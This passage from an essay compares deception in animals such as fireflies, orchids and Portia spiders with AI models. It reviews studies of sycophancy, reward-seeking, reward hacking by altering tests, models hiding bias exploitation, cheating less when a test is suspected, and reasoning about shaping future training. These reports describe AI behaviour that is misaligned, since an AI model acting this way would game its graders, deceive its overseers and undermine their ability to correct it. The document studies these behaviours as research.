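The *Photuris* female also passes the functional tests. Artiga and Paternotte think she surely has no beliefs or intentions, but under Ward's behavioural definitions this can be tested. Her conditional answers don't settle the question, since a fixed list of rules could produce them. Researchers could feed her as many fireflies as she would eat and see whether she still answered males. If she stopped, she would seem to have been answering in order to catch them, but a simple effect of hunger on flashing would produce the same result. The behavioural definition therefore risks counting any sufficiently responsive mechanism as an intention.

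Sycophancy is harder to classify. Training favours agreement because raters choose it, and on Artiga and Paternotte's account, whether the behaviour is deceptive depends on why they choose it. If raters choose a sycophantic answer because they can't tell that it is wrong, misleading them helps explain why the behaviour exists, so it is deceptive. If they choose it because they enjoy agreement, any false belief is a by-product, and the behaviour is closer to flattery. Evidence from Anthropic's raters suggests that both happen.

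The survey *AI Deception* (2025) uses a functional definition of deception that ignores intentions but requires the AI system to benefit. It isn't obvious what counts as a benefit to a language model. The closest equivalent to leaving more offspring is probably having the behaviour reinforced in training. That benefit may not last, since users who tried a GPT-4o update liked its flattery, but OpenAI later withdrew the update because of it.

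Under the intentional definition, a model deceives a user only if it doesn't believe what it tells them. A model plausibly meets this condition if it answers a neutral question correctly but gives a wrong answer after the user has expressed a view, whereas a model that never had the right answer doesn't. Researchers would also have to show that the model agrees in order to influence the user, for instance by showing that it would correct the user if approval didn't depend on agreeing.

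### What each side can object to in the other

Artiga and Paternotte argue that intentional accounts of deception face a dilemma. If deception requires intentions, then fireflies don't deceive, and most researchers in the field have been misusing the word. If defenders drop that requirement, their accounts can't distinguish deception from error. Intention is also hard to establish in animals that might have it. After hurting his hand in a fight, a chimpanzee named Yeroen limped only when his rival was around. An observer can reasonably call this deceptive without knowing what Yeroen had in mind. It is also hard to establish whether AI models have intentions, but they can mislead users either way.

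Defenders of intentional accounts can reply that the functional definition groups together senders that respond very differently when the receiver changes. If male bees stopped responding to one alkene, an orchid population would need many generations to adjust, whereas a person who knew what the bees were looking for could try another scent the same day.

Function also depends on a history of selection, and someone who invents a lie on the spot isn't using a trait that selection has favoured. Artiga and Paternotte let the liar's intention supply the function instead, so their unified account still relies on intention when deception is improvised. *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) was originally going to explain deception as manipulation, but changed course partly because of Artiga and Paternotte's paper. It goes further than they do, arguing that a person can deceive without being aware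 that their behaviour has that function.

The functional definition seems better for deciding whether a receiver has been deceived. How much the sender knows about the receiver is a separate question and a matter of degree.

### Trial and error in a spider's web

Selection fits signals to receivers over generations, but an individual *Portia*, a jumping spider that vibrates other spiders' webs, can do some of the fitting itself. In 1993 Robert Jackson and Stimson Wilcox reported that *Portia* tries many different vibrations on a web and repeats one when it gets a useful response from the resident spider. If that signal stops working, *Portia* goes back to varying its vibrations.

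This lets *Portia* hunt spiders that its ancestors never met. It also weakens a common defence, because a resident that learns to ignore one pattern may face a different one a few minutes later. But *Portia* needs no more knowledge of the receiver than Ponce and colleagues' algorithm needed of a monkey's neuron. It only has to keep the patterns that move the resident in the right direction.

*Portia* may still know more than this. In laboratory tests it can choose a roundabout route to its prey before setting off, and follow it even when it loses sight of the prey on the way. That suggests it represents where the prey is, but doesn't show that it represents what the prey can sense or what would fool it. Better evidence would be a *Portia* that learned something about a spider's senses in one setting, such as that it couldn't feel slow vibrations, and used this in another without further trials.

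Preference training resembles both processes. Like selection, it changes the sender between attempts without the sender having to notice what worked. Like *Portia*'s hunting, it modifies one individual using feedback on that individual's own behaviour. An AI agent can also use trial and error within a single task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by the evaluator METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. The model was gathering information about how the receiver judged its answers, rather than just varying them until one passed.

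### Exploiting a bias from its description

A sender that can use a description of the receiver doesn't need trials. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases. The model also exploited the other five, although it had never been rewarded for doing so.

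Marks's model could exploit a bias at its first opportunity because it had information about the bias and a general tendency to use such information. Blind exploitation can't do this, because it strengthens only what some receiver has already responded to. A developer who watched only for outputs that training had rewarded would have missed the model's exploitation of the last five biases.

The researchers also trained the model not to reveal what it was doing. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that an open copy of this model never admitted to exploiting the biases when tested with ordinary questions. The paper adds that nobody could detect these biases from the model's outputs alone, because the biases are fictional and an outsider has no reason to find chocolate in those outputs suspicious.

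Marks and colleagues deliberately built the behaviour into their model, so their experiment shows that a model can exploit a receiver using a description of it, but not that ordinary training produces such models. Højmark and colleagues looked for the tendency in models not trained to have it. They studied sensitivity to a *grader*, which is any process that scores a model's outputs, such as a reward model or a set of software tests. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards, though a model can earn high rewards without doing either.

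It is hard to tell from behaviour whether a model serves the user or the grader when both want the same thing. The researchers therefore made the user's and grader's preferences conflict. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and a second copy on documents that reversed the preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, never what AI models did, so the models couldn't simply copy behaviour from the documents. If each copy then wrote code in the style its grader supposedly preferred, the original model was probably sensitive to graders.

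Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run for capabilities only, with no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed the tool to finish the work. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if the documents had said that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9 per cent if they had said it rewards honesty. The figures for an early version were 40 and 24 per cent. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided with the grader more often against users and OpenAI's leadership. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

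This is fairly strong evidence that the late model used what it had learned about the grader. But it comes from one training run, and the increase was small or uncertain on some tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend.

Researchers can also read a model's written reasoning, but a model may mention a grader without letting it affect what it does. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models rewarded for misbehaving, therefore records separately whether the reasoning mentions the grader, treats the grader as a reason to comply, or suspects a test. The reasoning can also omit a grader that the model is representing internally. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 had internal representations of graders that it didn't always put into words. When Anthropic suppressed these representations during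 training, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the representations had evidently been influencing what it did.

### How a knowing exploiter differs

A sender that reasons about the receiver, as an AI model can, may act on a mistaken theory of what the receiver responds to. An orchid can't make this mistake, because selection keeps only what has worked on real bees. OpenAI describes how a model might correctly recognise that it is being tested on whether it refuses dangerous requests, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience. Its attempt to please the grader would then fail.

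Such a sender can also behave differently when it thinks someone is checking. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task on which they tended to cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The results cover a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative. The line might also have worked as a reminder to behave well, though it would then be odd that it had so little effect on the earlier model.

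An orchid smells the same in a cage as it does in the wild, so a biologist can study there how it deceives bees. But if a model's behaviour depends on what it concludes about a test, a good result may show only that it recognised the test. Better-informed raters would still help, though a model that understood what they could now check might switch to exploiting something they still couldn't check.

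In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how training on its current actions might affect later models. In some cases it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely in future. The researchers noticed this while reading transcripts from routine evaluations for the safety organisation Apollo Research. They hadn't tried to elicit it, and the tasks didn't mention training.

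Here the receiver is the training process, and its response is how it changes the model. An orchid, by contrast, can't choose its scent to influence which scents its descendants will have. In the examples Højmark and Newman found, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it took to be its developers' own, so this wasn't deception under either definition. They warn that a model with other goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training so that its goals don't change, then pursue them later.

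### The case for a stepping stone

Blind exploitation might lead to this kind of knowledge because working out what a grader checks is useful in almost every training environment. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts in each of many environments, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a flaw in the grader. The model will find a flaw in about 10 per cent of the environments. If thinking about the grader raises the chance to 1 in 500, the model will find one in about 86 per cent. Training that rewards the exploits would then also reward the habit of thinking about graders.

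Some of Højmark and colleagues' results fit this account. They tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks. Both had learned to pass by altering the tests, a form of *reward hacking*, which means passing in a way the designers didn't intend. The average shift towards the grader's preferred code style rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents about code style never mentioned altering tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to alter tests. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's reasoning about future training also grew out of elaborate reasoning about graders and rewards.

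Learned reward hacking can lead to worse behaviour too. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues told a language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real Anthropic coding environments where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat. It also began to feign good behaviour, cooperate with people who had harmful aims and sabotage code, though the training had rewarded none of these. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations but not when it worked as an agent.

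Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour, and more varied safety training helped too. The most informative remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but mostly without the other misbehaviour. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy because later work by Jan Dubiński and colleagues found that undesirable behaviour can remain.

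### The case for a separate path

The success of inoculation prompting also counts against a simple stepping-stone account. The model performed much the same exploits with and without the prompt, so exploiting the grader alone can't have caused the wider misbehaviour. The misbehaviour apparently depended on whether the model had grounds to treat the exploits as forbidden. A model could hardly make that distinction unless it already represented something about what its developers wanted.

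MacDiarmid's model also had some knowledge from the start, since the researchers had told it how to cheat. Marks's model got its knowledge of reward models from documents too. Language models are trained on a lot of text about AI training before they receive any reward, so their knowledge of graders could come mainly from text, and reward would then teach them to use it.

In nature, animals and plants that exploit a bias without understanding the receiver don't usually seem to develop that understanding later. *Ophrys* orchids have deceived insects for millions of years without developing anything like a mind. This is weak evidence about AI, since a plant has no nervous system from which a mind could develop, but *Photuris* females do have one and may still rely on fixed rules. Once a simple rule catches enough prey, understanding the prey better may add too little benefit for evolution to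 favor it. Similarly, padding answers to the WebGPT questions produced nearly all of the available gain in score, so a theory of the reward model could add little.

The stepping-stone account is plausible for conspicuous cheating by models that already have a good deal of information about graders. It is much less plausible for biases toward length or a confident tone, which a model can exploit without doing anything it has learned to treat as cheating. Researchers could test this by training separate copies of one model on the two kinds of exploit, with equal rewards, and measuring each copy's sensitivity to graders throughout training.

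Developers could also check whether a model's sensitivity to the grader came before its exploits. Biologists have to infer from living species whether a frog's call or the preference for it came first, but developers can save a model at every stage of training and test each version. Sensitivity to the grader rises across the four saved versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied, but their results don't show whether particular exploits appeared before it. Even a clear order wouldn't show that one caused the other. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Applying that method to the o3 versions might show whether training rewarded reasoning about the grader directly or strengthened it along with something else.
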